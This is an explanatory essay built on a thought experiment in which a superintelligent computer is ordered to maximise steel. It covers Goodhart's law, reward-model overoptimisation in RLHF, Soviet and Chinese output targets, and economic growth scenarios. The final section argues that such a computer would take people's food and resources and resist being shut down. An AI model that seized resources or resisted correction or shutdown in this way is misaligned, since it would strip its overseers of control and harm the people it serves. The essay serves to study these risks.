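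Heat would therefore endanger people long before the computer ran short of iron. After 14 years of annual doubling, the mills would have used about one part in 46,000 of the crust's iron. People could survive until then at the latest, but they would probably die out sooner. If the computer had stopped delivering food, most would have died years earlier.

Solar power would warm the Earth less, because sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway adds no extra heat when a solar panel absorbs it first. The extra warming comes from light that the Earth used to reflect. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, the same model gives a rise of about 27 °C. That is not enough for the planet to start losing its water, but it is much more than people could stand in most places, and the panels would leave no sunlight for crops.

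Making the steel with coal would add a greenhouse effect that would threaten people before the waste heat did. Steelmakers now emit 1.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. If output doubled every year, within about nine years they would emit as much carbon as the whole atmosphere contains by Freitas's estimate, though oceans and forests would absorb some of it. A superintelligence could avoid this by splitting the ore with electricity, which releases oxygen. Treating all the crust's iron that way would release several hundred times as much oxygen as the air holds now and raise the air pressure to roughly a hundred times its present level.

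The computer's equipment would also fail if output kept doubling. In the year it processed the last of the crust's iron, the Earth's surface would have to reach between 1,500 and 1,700 °C to radiate the heat away, and steel melts at about 1,500 °C. Freitas's formula for the heat a planet can radiate gives more workable schedules. The computer could process the crust in about 2,500 years if the surface stayed at the boiling point of water, or in 33 years if the machinery worked at 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C). The speed depends on how much heat the machines can withstand, unless the computer moves the work off the planet.

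### Steel or machinery

The whole Earth could not become steel, because about two-thirds of its mass is oxygen, silicon, magnesium and other elements that would be left over as slag. Most of the iron is already metal, in the core, so the computer wouldn't need to separate it from oxygen, but it would need to remove 2,900 kilometres of rock and cool what lay underneath. Taking the planet apart against its own gravity requires about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which is 45 million years of the sunlight that reaches the Earth but only about a week of the Sun's total output. The computer would therefore do better to build solar collectors in space before mining the core.

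Steel also contains carbon. At 0.2 per cent, which is typical of ordinary structural steel, the crust's iron would need about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ tonnes of carbon. Carbonate rocks hold more than enough, about 10¹⁶ tonnes by Freitas's estimate. The whole planet's iron would need nearly 400 times as much carbon as those rocks contain, so the computer would have to find most of it deeper down. All living things together hold only about 10¹² tonnes, too little to make much difference. People are an even poorer source of iron. An adult's body contains about 4 grams, so the human population would provide some 30,000 tonnes, less than the weight of steel the world's mills make in ten minutes. People in the story die because the computer takes their food, land and power, or overheats the planet, and hardly at all because it uses the material in their bodies.

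People disagree about what a patient computer would build first. *Prediction* argues that the Earth would become a giant computer, because more intelligence improves every later plan. One commenter on the essay objected that a solid sphere is a bad shape for a computer, since it has the least surface through which to lose heat, and that computers would work better in orbit around the Sun. The author replied that he had meant only the Earth's surface. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg also treats heat as a basic limit in his review of very large computers. Another commenter thought a giant factory more likely, because intelligence stops helping at some point. He argued that no amount of it would beat a chess master who had been given a large enough advantage, such as a rook. For steel this seems the stronger view, at least once the computer has worked out how to dig, smelt and shed heat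 efficiently, because extra computing would then use energy that the furnaces could use. The author replied that a maximiser could never be certain that it had no rival elsewhere in the universe, so more intelligence would always have some value. That may be true, but the computer would have to weigh that value against the steel it was giving up.

How long the computer waits also depends on how it values time. If a tonne later is worth as much as a tonne now, and every year spent on machinery increases the eventual total, it always has a reason to put off making steel for another year. A third commenter suggested that a machine might discount the future. Even a computer that valued steel 3 per cent less for each year of delay would wait up to 240 years to get the planet's iron instead of the crust's. It would not wait forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space it can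 reach grows no faster than the cube of the elapsed time, and an exponential discount eventually outweighs such growth.

The limit also depends on the ministry's wording. If the order means the amount of steel in existence at some final date, the steel in the computer's own machines counts towards the total, so the computer can leave them standing and convert only the parts made of other materials. If the order means the amount produced, as in industry statistics, the iron supply sets no limit. Worldsteel points out that steel can be recycled repeatedly without losing its properties, and the association's production figures include steel made from scrap. A computer that scored itself on those figures would need only energy, a few furnaces and some steel to melt down. One tonne, melted and recast every week, would count as 52 tonnes a year.

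## How a proxy comes apart from what it stands for

The ministry had good reasons for choosing steel as its proxy. In the twentieth century, a country that made a lot of steel also had the coal mines, railways, power stations and trained engineers needed to make it. It usually had builders, shipyards and machine shops that used the metal, and in a war it could make guns and tanks. An official who knew only the tonnage could therefore guess a good deal about the rest of the economy, and tonnage was easier to measure than prosperity.

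That correlation comes from countries where people mostly made steel because somebody had a use for it. The world now makes about 225 kilograms a year for each person. If output doubled every year for 14 years, that would rise to roughly 3,700 tonnes, and no statistics exist for a country that makes that much. The computer can also make steel without most of the things that used to accompany it, since its machines don't need homes or shops.

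### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

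Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the ministry compares a thousand districts and copies the methods of the one with the highest steel output. That district probably has good methods and also had some luck, such as a mild winter or a weighing error in its favour. Its methods will do less well elsewhere than its tonnage suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to address, because Bayesian statistics can be used to calculate how far to discount a high score.

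Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. The officials may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line from steel to prosperity that is accurate up to half a tonne a head but misses a curve beyond that. The relationship may also change at some point, for example when the mills start taking the wagons that carry grain. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between these first two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that a sharp change of behaviour at large scale is hard to anticipate.

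Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the measure instead of observing it. If engineers and railways produced both the steel and the prosperity, building furnaces raises steel output without raising prosperity. In the crudest case, the computer changes only the recorded figure, for example by melting and recasting the same tonne every week. Acting on a shared cause can also make the measure less informative. If the ministry gave every district equally good engineers, steel and prosperity might both rise, but the remaining differences in tonnage would be a weaker guide to which districts were prosperous.

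Adversarial Goodhart needs another agent with aims of its own, such as a factory manager who pads the tonnage to earn a bonus.

The thought experiment depends on the extremal and causal mechanisms. With regressional Goodhart alone, the ministry would get less prosperity than it expected from the tonnage, but more than it had before. The story doesn't require anyone to cheat. The computer could count as a second agent, because Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category includes agents whose aims the regulator has tied to its own measure. But they say such agents do their damage through the other mechanisms, as the steel computer does.

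### Value plus error

A small calculation shows how much depends on the kind of error. Let each plan have a true value V to the people of the country, and let its proxy score be M = V + X, where X is the error. Measure all three from their averages, so that a plan with V = 0 is an ordinary one. If V and X are independent and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then the expected value of a plan with score m is

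E[V | M = m] = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula as their model of regressional Goodhart. When the two variances are equal, half of any extra score is real value.

Suppose both variances are 1. The best-scoring of a thousand plans will have a score of about 4.6 and a value of about 2.3, and the best-scoring of a million will have a score of about 6.9 and a value of about 3.4. A planner who could see V directly would choose plans with values of 3.2 and 4.9. Choosing by the proxy therefore gives 71 per cent of the possible gain, however many plans the computer compares. Halving every score would correct the ministry's expectations without changing which plan came first.

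The result changes completely if large errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme result shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed. If V stays the same but the error has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², which is heavy-tailed and also has a variance of 1, the correlation between score and value across all plans is still 0.71.

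| Proxy score | Expected value with normal error | Expected value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a moderate score is as good a sign of value as it is with the normal error, but an extreme score is almost no evidence of value. A value above 5 occurs in about one plan in 3.5 million, and an error above 5 in about one in 600, so a very high score is nearly always due to a large error. Very high scores are also much more common. About one plan in 4,500 scores above 10, compared with one in a trillion when the error is normal. An official who checked a few hundred ordinary plans could easily miss the difference between the two kinds of error.

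Steel tonnage plausibly has a heavy-tailed error as a measure of prosperity. Steel can do people only a limited amount of good, but an ingenious enough plan can produce a billion times more of it than they could use.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the table's last column. They assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by a clear margin, so that for some p greater than 1,

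tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Under these assumptions, E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t increases. So if a computer accepts only plans with very high scores, their average value will be close to that of plans picked at random.

There is also a proof for errors with light tails. If the value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t rises, then the expected value of V grows without limit as the threshold rises. A normally distributed error meets the condition on X. Under these conditions, optimisation will still increase the value even if the error is much larger than the value in ordinary plans.

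"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first result, since it leaves people no worse off than an average plan would, whereas in the steel story they starve. Maximising the proxy does active harm, rather than just wasting effort, only if the error depends on the value. It does in the steel story, because the plans that produce the most surplus steel also take the most coal and transport from everyone else.

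Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out what dependence does. If value has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then under joint normality the expected value at a high score m is close to

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They apply this where value varies more than the error, so value always rises with the score. But the fraction can be negative when the error varies more. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected value by a quarter of a point, even though no distribution has a heavy tail. In another of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to accompany low values, and optimisation drives the expected value to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang,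 2024) gives the worst case. The error averages zero and has the same variance whatever the plan's value, but its tail is thickest for the worst plans, so the expected value of the top-scoring plans falls without limit.

The reassuring theorem can also fail in less extreme cases where the error depends on V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every value of V and the errors are light-tailed. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre plan with a large error than from an excellent plan with none, so the expected value of high-scoring plans falls back to zero.

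### Over-optimised reward models

AI developers met the same problem when they began training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, which is a proxy for human judgement.

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured what happens when optimisation against a proxy goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the labels. They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the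 proxy selects the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The gold model scored the results but was not used in the optimisation.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their behaviour separates. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, the gold score R follows

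R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each case. The first curve is a parabola. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gain has gone. With reinforcement learning the decline is gentler, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the first formula from tests with n up to 1,000 and then checked it with n up to 60,000, where it held. That is a smaller stretch than it sounds, because d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2.

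Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more. A proxy that equals the value plus independent normal noise cannot produce a falling curve, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

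Developers commonly keep the trained model close to the original by subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from its score. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty had no measurable benefit over stopping training early, though they thought this might depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues show why such a penalty can fail completely when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original system has an average score of zero and one chance in 10¹⁸ of scoring above a million. A new system that scores above a million once in 100,000 tries, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score of at least 10. Its divergence from the original is only about 0.0003, so the penalty is tiny, and the quality of nearly all its answers is unchanged.

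They then examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But light-tailed, independent errors should do no lasting harm, so they don't explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores. They prefer the explanation that the errors were not independent, since answers that exploit a proxy's mistakes may tend to be bad. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

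### Later experiments

The rise and fall can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality. A different curve fitted about as well, so the evidence supports the shape more strongly than the exact formula. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation in RLHF, in direct methods and in systems that select among finished answers.

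Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of having more preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In this model, the best achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL divergence between the trained and original models or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This implies that developers should let the divergence grow as they collect more comparisons, but only logarithmically.

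They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels were free of noise, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence is again weaker for the exact form than for slow growth. If the square-root form is right, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises peak quality by only about 40 per cent. Quality was judged by the gold model rather than by people, and Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work.

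### When optimising a proxy still helps

Schools, firms and governments rely on imperfect measures, many of which do more good than harm. Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that metrics are useful for understanding systems and motivating people, and that naive use causes the damage. The theory supports him under certain conditions.

Strongly optimising a proxy keeps raising the true value if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of that value, and the value has no upper limit, as when both are normally distributed. It can also do so when the errors are heavy-tailed, provided the value has an even heavier tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this benign Goodhart. Choosing inventions may be an example. Most are worthless and a few are worth a fortune, so a judge who makes moderate mistakes should still back the highest-rated ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi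 use "benign" for cases in which the proxy gradually stops distinguishing between the top candidates but their value keeps rising.

If the errors have thicker tails than the value, the planner has to be less selective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, as a rough limit, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9 this means taking about the top half, and at 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and picking the best of a million plans would require one within a trillionth of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the limits are much looser, and a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 would remain informative down to roughly the best plan in 50 billion.

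Stopping early therefore has value. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when people can convey very little about what they want, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will improve on the starting point, as long as the starting options differ in quality. So the ministry's order could have done good for a few months, as it does in the story.

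Replacing the measure as conditions change also helps. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds and training a new proxy for each raises the final gold score by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. Retraining the proxy reduces the part of the loss that comes from β, but ordinary noise remains.

A fixed measure can stay reliable under strong optimisation only if it contains enough information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues put a lower bound on how much. In their simplest case, each possible outcome is either acceptable or not, and a capable agent can bring about only some of them. If one outcome in a thousand is acceptable and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being within the agent's reach, the objective must contain about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, for the result to be acceptable even half the time.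 The order "make as much steel as possible" is 30 characters long, or 240 bits in ordinary text encoding. Marklund and colleagues expect real tasks to need vastly more than half a megabyte, because describing a single safe outcome for an AI programmer might take terabytes. But the bound assumes that knowing whether one outcome is acceptable gives no information about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but people can also judge unfamiliar outcomes by general principles, so the true requirement may be much lower.

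## Output targets in real economies

No government has given an order with as few conditions as the ministry's, but several have run much of an economy on output targets set in tonnes. Their history is imperfect evidence of how a superintelligence would act, because human officials cheated, misreported and made mistakes that it would not make. The history still shows how far a state will go to meet a target, and how much of the damage better planning could have prevented.

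### Soviet quotas

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, used a method called material balances. It listed the expected supplies and uses of each important good and adjusted the plan by hand until the two roughly matched. Ministries then split the totals into factory quotas in tonnes, metres or pieces, and a director's bonus and career depended on meeting the quota.

A quota like this measures one property of a product and leaves the rest to the factory. A thousand tonnes of steel sheet covers about 127,000 square metres at a thickness of 1 millimetre, and half that area at 2 millimetres. A mill with a quota in tonnes can meet it with less work by rolling thick sheet, even if its customers need thin sheet. If the planners count square metres instead, the mill has a reason to roll the sheet too thin. Soviet economists and newspapers complained about problems like these for decades.

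The evidence for these cases varies. The most famous, a factory that fulfils its quota by making one gigantic nail, is a cartoon from the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan counted them in tonnes. His complaint is better evidence, since a Soviet leader had little reason to invent it. Historians have documented the Ryazan affair in detail. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of the Ryazan region, promised in 1959 to triple its meat deliveries within a year. To keep the promise, officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock and bought meat from other regions. They announced success but had few animals left for 1960, and Larionov killed himself as the fraud came to light.

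The best-told case comes from Spufford's half-fictional *Red Plenty*, which also makes it the weakest evidence. As Alexander retells it in his *Book Review*, a tyre factory has a machine that can make 100,000 tyres a year, but a planning mistake sets its quota at 150,000. The managers are afraid to point out the mistake, so they wreck the machine and report an accident, hoping to receive a new model that can make 150,000. But the factory that builds the machines has cancelled the new model because it was lighter, though more powerful, and the government measured that factory's output in kilograms. The managers get another old machine and keep the same quota. Alexander isn't sure how many of the book's stories are true, so this one is best taken as an illustration of how quotas can interact. He also doubts that gaming was the main problem. He reads the book as showing that allocation was a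 larger one, since a working factory could stand idle for lack of a single part that the plan had not assigned to it.

Spufford's general account of Soviet heavy industry is closer to the steel story than his dramatised scenes are. The industry's builders meant it as a step towards something else, and for a while the strategy seemed to work. Alexander reports growth of 7 to 10 per cent a year in the 1950s. Stalin had said in 1946 that the country would be secure once it made 60 million tonnes of steel a year, along with set amounts of pig iron, coal and oil. The country passed the steel figure by 1960, and in the late 1980s it made around 160 million tonnes a year, more than any other country. By then, Spufford writes, heavy industry absorbed a larger share of the economy's effort than it ever has anywhere else, and had "no effective stop signals except ruthless commands from above", which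 the leaders no longer gave. He mentions one economist's argument that by the end industry was destroying value by turning good materials into things nobody wanted, though that argument depends on how one prices goods that never had a market. The growth in tonnage did not require anyone to cheat, because mills made steel for mining machines, the machines dug ore for the mills, and every step met a quota.

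### China's steel campaign

China's 1958 steel campaign comes closest to the ministry's order. It was part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise the country within a few years. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* describes the aim as outproducing Britain while reaching communism before the Soviet Union did. Steel was the main measure of progress. China had made 5.35 million tonnes in 1957, about a quarter of Britain's output, and the first plan for 1958 called for about 6.2 million. In August, party leaders meeting at Beidaihe raised the target to 10.7 million, double the previous year's output. By then two-thirds of the year had passed, and the mills had made less than half of the new target.

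Nobody could build enough modern mills in four months, so the party turned to the villages. Peasants built small furnaces of brick and clay in fields and courtyards. By the usual estimate, about 90 million people dug ore, felled trees for charcoal or tended the fires. Few knew anything about metal, so the party paid for dozens of documentary films to teach them. Some districts with a tradition of metalworking produced usable steel and copper, but most furnaces yielded only brittle pig iron, too impure for the mills to use. Where ore ran short, people melted cooking pots, door fittings and farm tools. The resulting metal counted as output, so the campaign could raise recorded production while reducing the amount of useful metal in the country.

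In December the government announced a total of 11.08 million tonnes. About 3 million tonnes of that was worthless metal from the small furnaces, and later official statistics give 8 million for the year. Output of real steel had still risen by half. The encyclopaedia article *Great Leap Forward* quotes the economist Dwight Perkins, who judged that the Leap's enormous investments raised production modestly or not at all.

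Farming suffered the greater damage. The crop of autumn 1958 was good, but part of it rotted in the fields because so many people were working at the furnaces. According to An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, the government also recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities that year, about twice the industrial workforce of 1957. Investment rose from 24.9 per cent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 per cent in 1959, and most of it went to heavy industry.

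Meanwhile, local officials competed to exaggerate grain yields. The government announced a 1958 harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. Output then fell by 15 per cent in 1959 and by another 16 per cent in 1960. The government took about 40 per cent of the 1959 harvest, compared with 25 per cent in 1957, though it sold some of this grain back to the villages. An and colleagues cite estimates of 18.5 to 30 million premature deaths. Meng, Qian and Yared give a range of 16.5 to 45 million in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015).

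### The causes of the famine

The Communist Party blamed the weather for the collapse in grain output. An and colleagues tested this by fitting a formula for output to provincial data on labour, nutrition, climate and farm organisation, then calculating how much each factor contributed to the collapse.

| Factor | Share of the fall in grain output |
|---|---|
| Taking too much grain from the peasants | 51.7% |
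| Moving labour and other resources to industry | 28.6% |
| Communal dining | 17.5% |
| Bad weather | 16.2% |
| Greater use of modern farm inputs | −15.8% |

Taking grain reduced the next harvest because underfed peasants had less strength to farm. The communal dining halls wasted food at harvest time and left less for the planting season. *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005) attributes 61 per cent of the fall to excessive procurement and the diversion of resources together, compared with 80 per cent in an earlier version of the analysis. Given such a large revision, the individual shares are rough. They also don't isolate the effect of the steel campaign, because many of the diverted workers went into construction and other industries.

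A smaller harvest does not have to cause a famine. Meng and colleagues found that the countryside kept enough food on average to avoid severe famine, and that in the famine years more people died in the regions that grew more food per head. They blame a procurement system that took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust to the actual harvest. Suppose one region expects 150 units of grain per head and owes the state 70, while another expects 100 and owes 20, so each plans to keep 80. If both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected, the first region keeps 50 units and the second keeps 60. If people need 55 to survive, the two regions together have just enough, but people starve in the region that grew more. Yang (2008), in *China's Agricultural Crisis and Famine of 1959–1961*, adds that the distribution system favoured the cities, so the shortage fell mainly on the people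 who grew the grain.

The famine was also bad for steel. Output reached nearly 19 million tonnes in 1960, then fell below 9 million in 1961 and below 7 million in 1962. A planner who wanted only steel and understood farming would have fed the peasants, because steelmaking in 1959 still depended on them. The Great Leap was therefore a poor attempt at maximising steel. An and colleagues attribute it to an impatient wish for industry, combined with a false belief that merging small farms into large collectives would make agriculture much more productive. A superintelligence would not have made that mistake, but the planners had seen farm output grow as the government formed collectives between 1953 and 1957, and the invented yields of 1958 seemed to confirm their belief.

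### Cheating, false reports and the wrong target

Soviet and Chinese planning failed in three easily confused ways, and only the third is also the steel-maximiser's failure. First, subordinates gamed the measure, as when mills rolled their sheet too thick. Second, the centre received false reports, as when Chinese officials in 1958 reported grain that did not exist. Third, the centre sincerely pursued the wrong quantity, as the Soviet leadership did when it kept adding steel capacity.

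A more capable planner would do much better on the other two, since it could specify the thickness of every sheet and measure the harvest from satellites. But computing power alone would not end cheating, as Parson argues in *Max*. In his imagined economy, an AI also called Max has unlimited computing power and at first sets each firm's inputs and outputs, as the old planners did. Human managers would still have information that Max lacked, and they could use it to cut quality, skim off supplies or mistreat their workers. Tighter instructions would reduce this cheating but not end it. The steel computer avoids the problem only because it eventually replaces the managers with machines.

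When the target is wrong, obeying it fully can make things worse. In the economy of a hundred workers, with welfare again measured as √s + √f, welfare is 10 if everyone obeys an order to make only steel. If managers secretly keep 15 workers on the farms, welfare is about 13.1, close to the maximum of 14.1. People evaded orders in real planned economies too. Chinese peasants hid grain from the collectors, and in *Red Plenty* a Siberian pig farmer illegally buys spare timber from a factory so that his animals won't freeze. A planner that could track all the grain and timber would stop this evasion.

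Better information would have saved lives in China because the leaders had aims besides steel. From 1961 they moved labour back to the farms and took less grain from them, and harvests recovered. The steel computer would have no other aims, so the same information would give it no reason to change course.

### Growth without a planner

The steel story uses central planning to give one objective control of everything. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, reaches a similar end with no planner and no order. He imagines superintelligence arriving in an economy of competing firms whose governments avoid interfering with markets. Some economists hold that competition favours firms that grow fast, whatever their managers want, and that growth depends mostly on retained earnings. For all firms together, these are

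retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − net taxes.

Pueyo asks what happens to each term when technology is almost unlimited and competition selects for the largest total. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. He doesn't assume that machines will be cheaper, because human bodies consist of common, easily recycled elements and most machines need scarce ones. Payments to owners also fall, since a firm that pays dividends to households has less to reinvest than one owned by other firms or by nobody. Senior managers and shareholders are therefore displaced along with everyone else.

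*Ascended Economy?* by Alexander describes a simpler mechanism, in which two companies trade steel and mining robots with each other. Whether the pair can grow depends on the ratio of the steel made from the ore a robot digs in its lifetime to the steel the robot contains, which Alexander leaves out. If a robot contains 10 tonnes of steel and digs enough ore to make 12, the stock of robots can grow by 20 per cent each generation and increase a thousandfold in 38 generations. If it digs enough to make only 9, the stock shrinks to nothing unless somebody outside the pair supplies steel.

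The obvious objection is that in a market, unlike in Soviet industry, the price of steel falls and the mills close if nobody wants more of it. One commenter on Alexander's essay doubted that anything could replace the consumer, since even an economy with almost no jobs would contain a few million extremely rich people who owned the machines. Alexander partly agrees. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every firm should serve some human demand unless a loop forms by accident. He thinks such accidents are possible. Two pricing programs once raised the price of a book about fly genetics above 20 million dollars. He also worries about long chains of firms in which each serves the next slightly badly. If each of a hundred links preserved 99 per cent of what the final customer wanted, only 37 per cent would remain.

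Pueyo argues that demand comes from whoever has money to spend. If people receive minimal wages and no profits, nearly all the remaining demand comes from firms buying equipment from one another to grow. Prices would still stop production that no firm wanted, but they wouldn't reflect people's desire for bread if those people had no income. Pueyo also argues that a tiny share of an enormous economy might not be enough to live on. If growth happened mostly in online services while land and food stayed scarce, rich firms could push up the price of food, as demand for biofuels has done in recent famines.

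The disagreement is largely about whether ownerless firms could grow from a small base. Alexander supposes that artificial agents might hold 0.1 per cent of the economy's money and concludes that the other 99.9 per cent would still serve people. But that small share could grow. If all capital earned 10 per cent a year, and human owners spent 3 per cent of their capital each year while ownerless firms reinvested everything, the ownerless firms would hold half of all capital after about 250 years. In an economy that doubled every year, with owners spending the same fraction of their returns, it would take a little over 40. This supports Pueyo, but a government could ban ownerless firms, or cancel their advantage in the first case by taxing them at 3 per cent of their capital a year. His scenario therefore depends on his political assumption. He defends it by arguing that global competition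 makes markets hard to control and that human owners living off such firms would be parasites in an unstable position. He proposes changing what competition rewards, for example by steering customers towards firms that pay good wages and use few resources.

The argument therefore does not require central planning, though central planning makes it much shorter, because the steel story requires only one bad order. Pueyo's scenario requires governments to stand aside for decades while competition removes people from both sides of the market. Even then, he is unsure whether firms that each maximise their own growth would maximise the growth of the whole economy.

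### Choosing an objective for an AI-run economy

Parson considers what an AI in charge of an economy should aim for, a question the ministry answered badly. He rejects production quotas, partly because they would intrude too much on people's liberty. He prefers a version of Max that lets people trade freely and then adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction. If making a tonne of steel does 50 dollars of damage to the neighbours' health, Max adds 50 dollars to its price. People still decide what to buy, so unwanted steel goes unsold.

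Correcting prices in this way might not require a complete account of the good society. But Max could also use its adjustments to favour the poor or discourage addiction, and then somebody would have to write down what counts as a better outcome. Defenders of markets can avoid this by assuming that people's purchases show what is good for them and by setting aside how wealth is distributed. Parson proposes a sum of individual welfare, adjusted by four settings: how much inequality matters, how much the future counts relative to the present, how much risk to accept, and how to weigh material consumption against things such as the natural environment. He expects this last setting to be the main control on the total size of the economy. A legislature could fix the settings by law, parties could fight elections over them, or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could decide.

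None of these settings could turn Max into a steel maximiser, because they all apply to a sum of people's welfare, and steel would count only through its effect on somebody's welfare. The sum would still need an accurate measure of welfare, and purchases are a poor one, because people buy things that harm them and later regret it. Parson suggests that each person have an AI assistant that learns from conversation and observation what they value on reflection, and passes Max only what Max needs. The assistant's estimate is also a proxy, and Max would optimise the whole economy against it. Given the stakes, Parson advises readers to be sceptical of his optimism about the objective.

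He considers capture the biggest risk. Anyone who could change Max's objective even slightly could become richer than any technology founder or reshape society, and the machine's apparent neutrality might hide what they had done. Limiting the public decision to a few broad settings leaves less room for favours to particular firms, but interested parties could still influence any of the many technical steps between those settings and an actual price. Parson's safeguards are transparency, vigilance and a right of appeal for people harmed by Max's decisions. These might expose a minister who changed the objective to favour his brother's steelworks. They would be less use against the ministry in the steel story, which gave its order openly and believed that more steel would be good for everyone.

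## Why a steel order would lead to seizing resources and resisting shutdown

A ministry that saw its people going hungry would presumably withdraw the steel order or switch the computer off. In the story it fails, because the order has already given the computer a reason to prevent either step. The reasoning has five premises:

1. The computer chooses the actions with the highest expected steel output.
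2. Controlling more resources and staying in operation both raise expected steel output.
3. People would object to what the computer is doing and could interfere with it.
4. The computer is able to stop them from interfering.
5. Nothing in its objective counts against stopping them.

If all five premises hold, the computer takes whatever resources it can use and resists shutdown, although nobody programmed it to seek power or to survive. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to explain why it takes people's food and fuel, and the other three explain why people can't take them back.

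### Choosing by expected output

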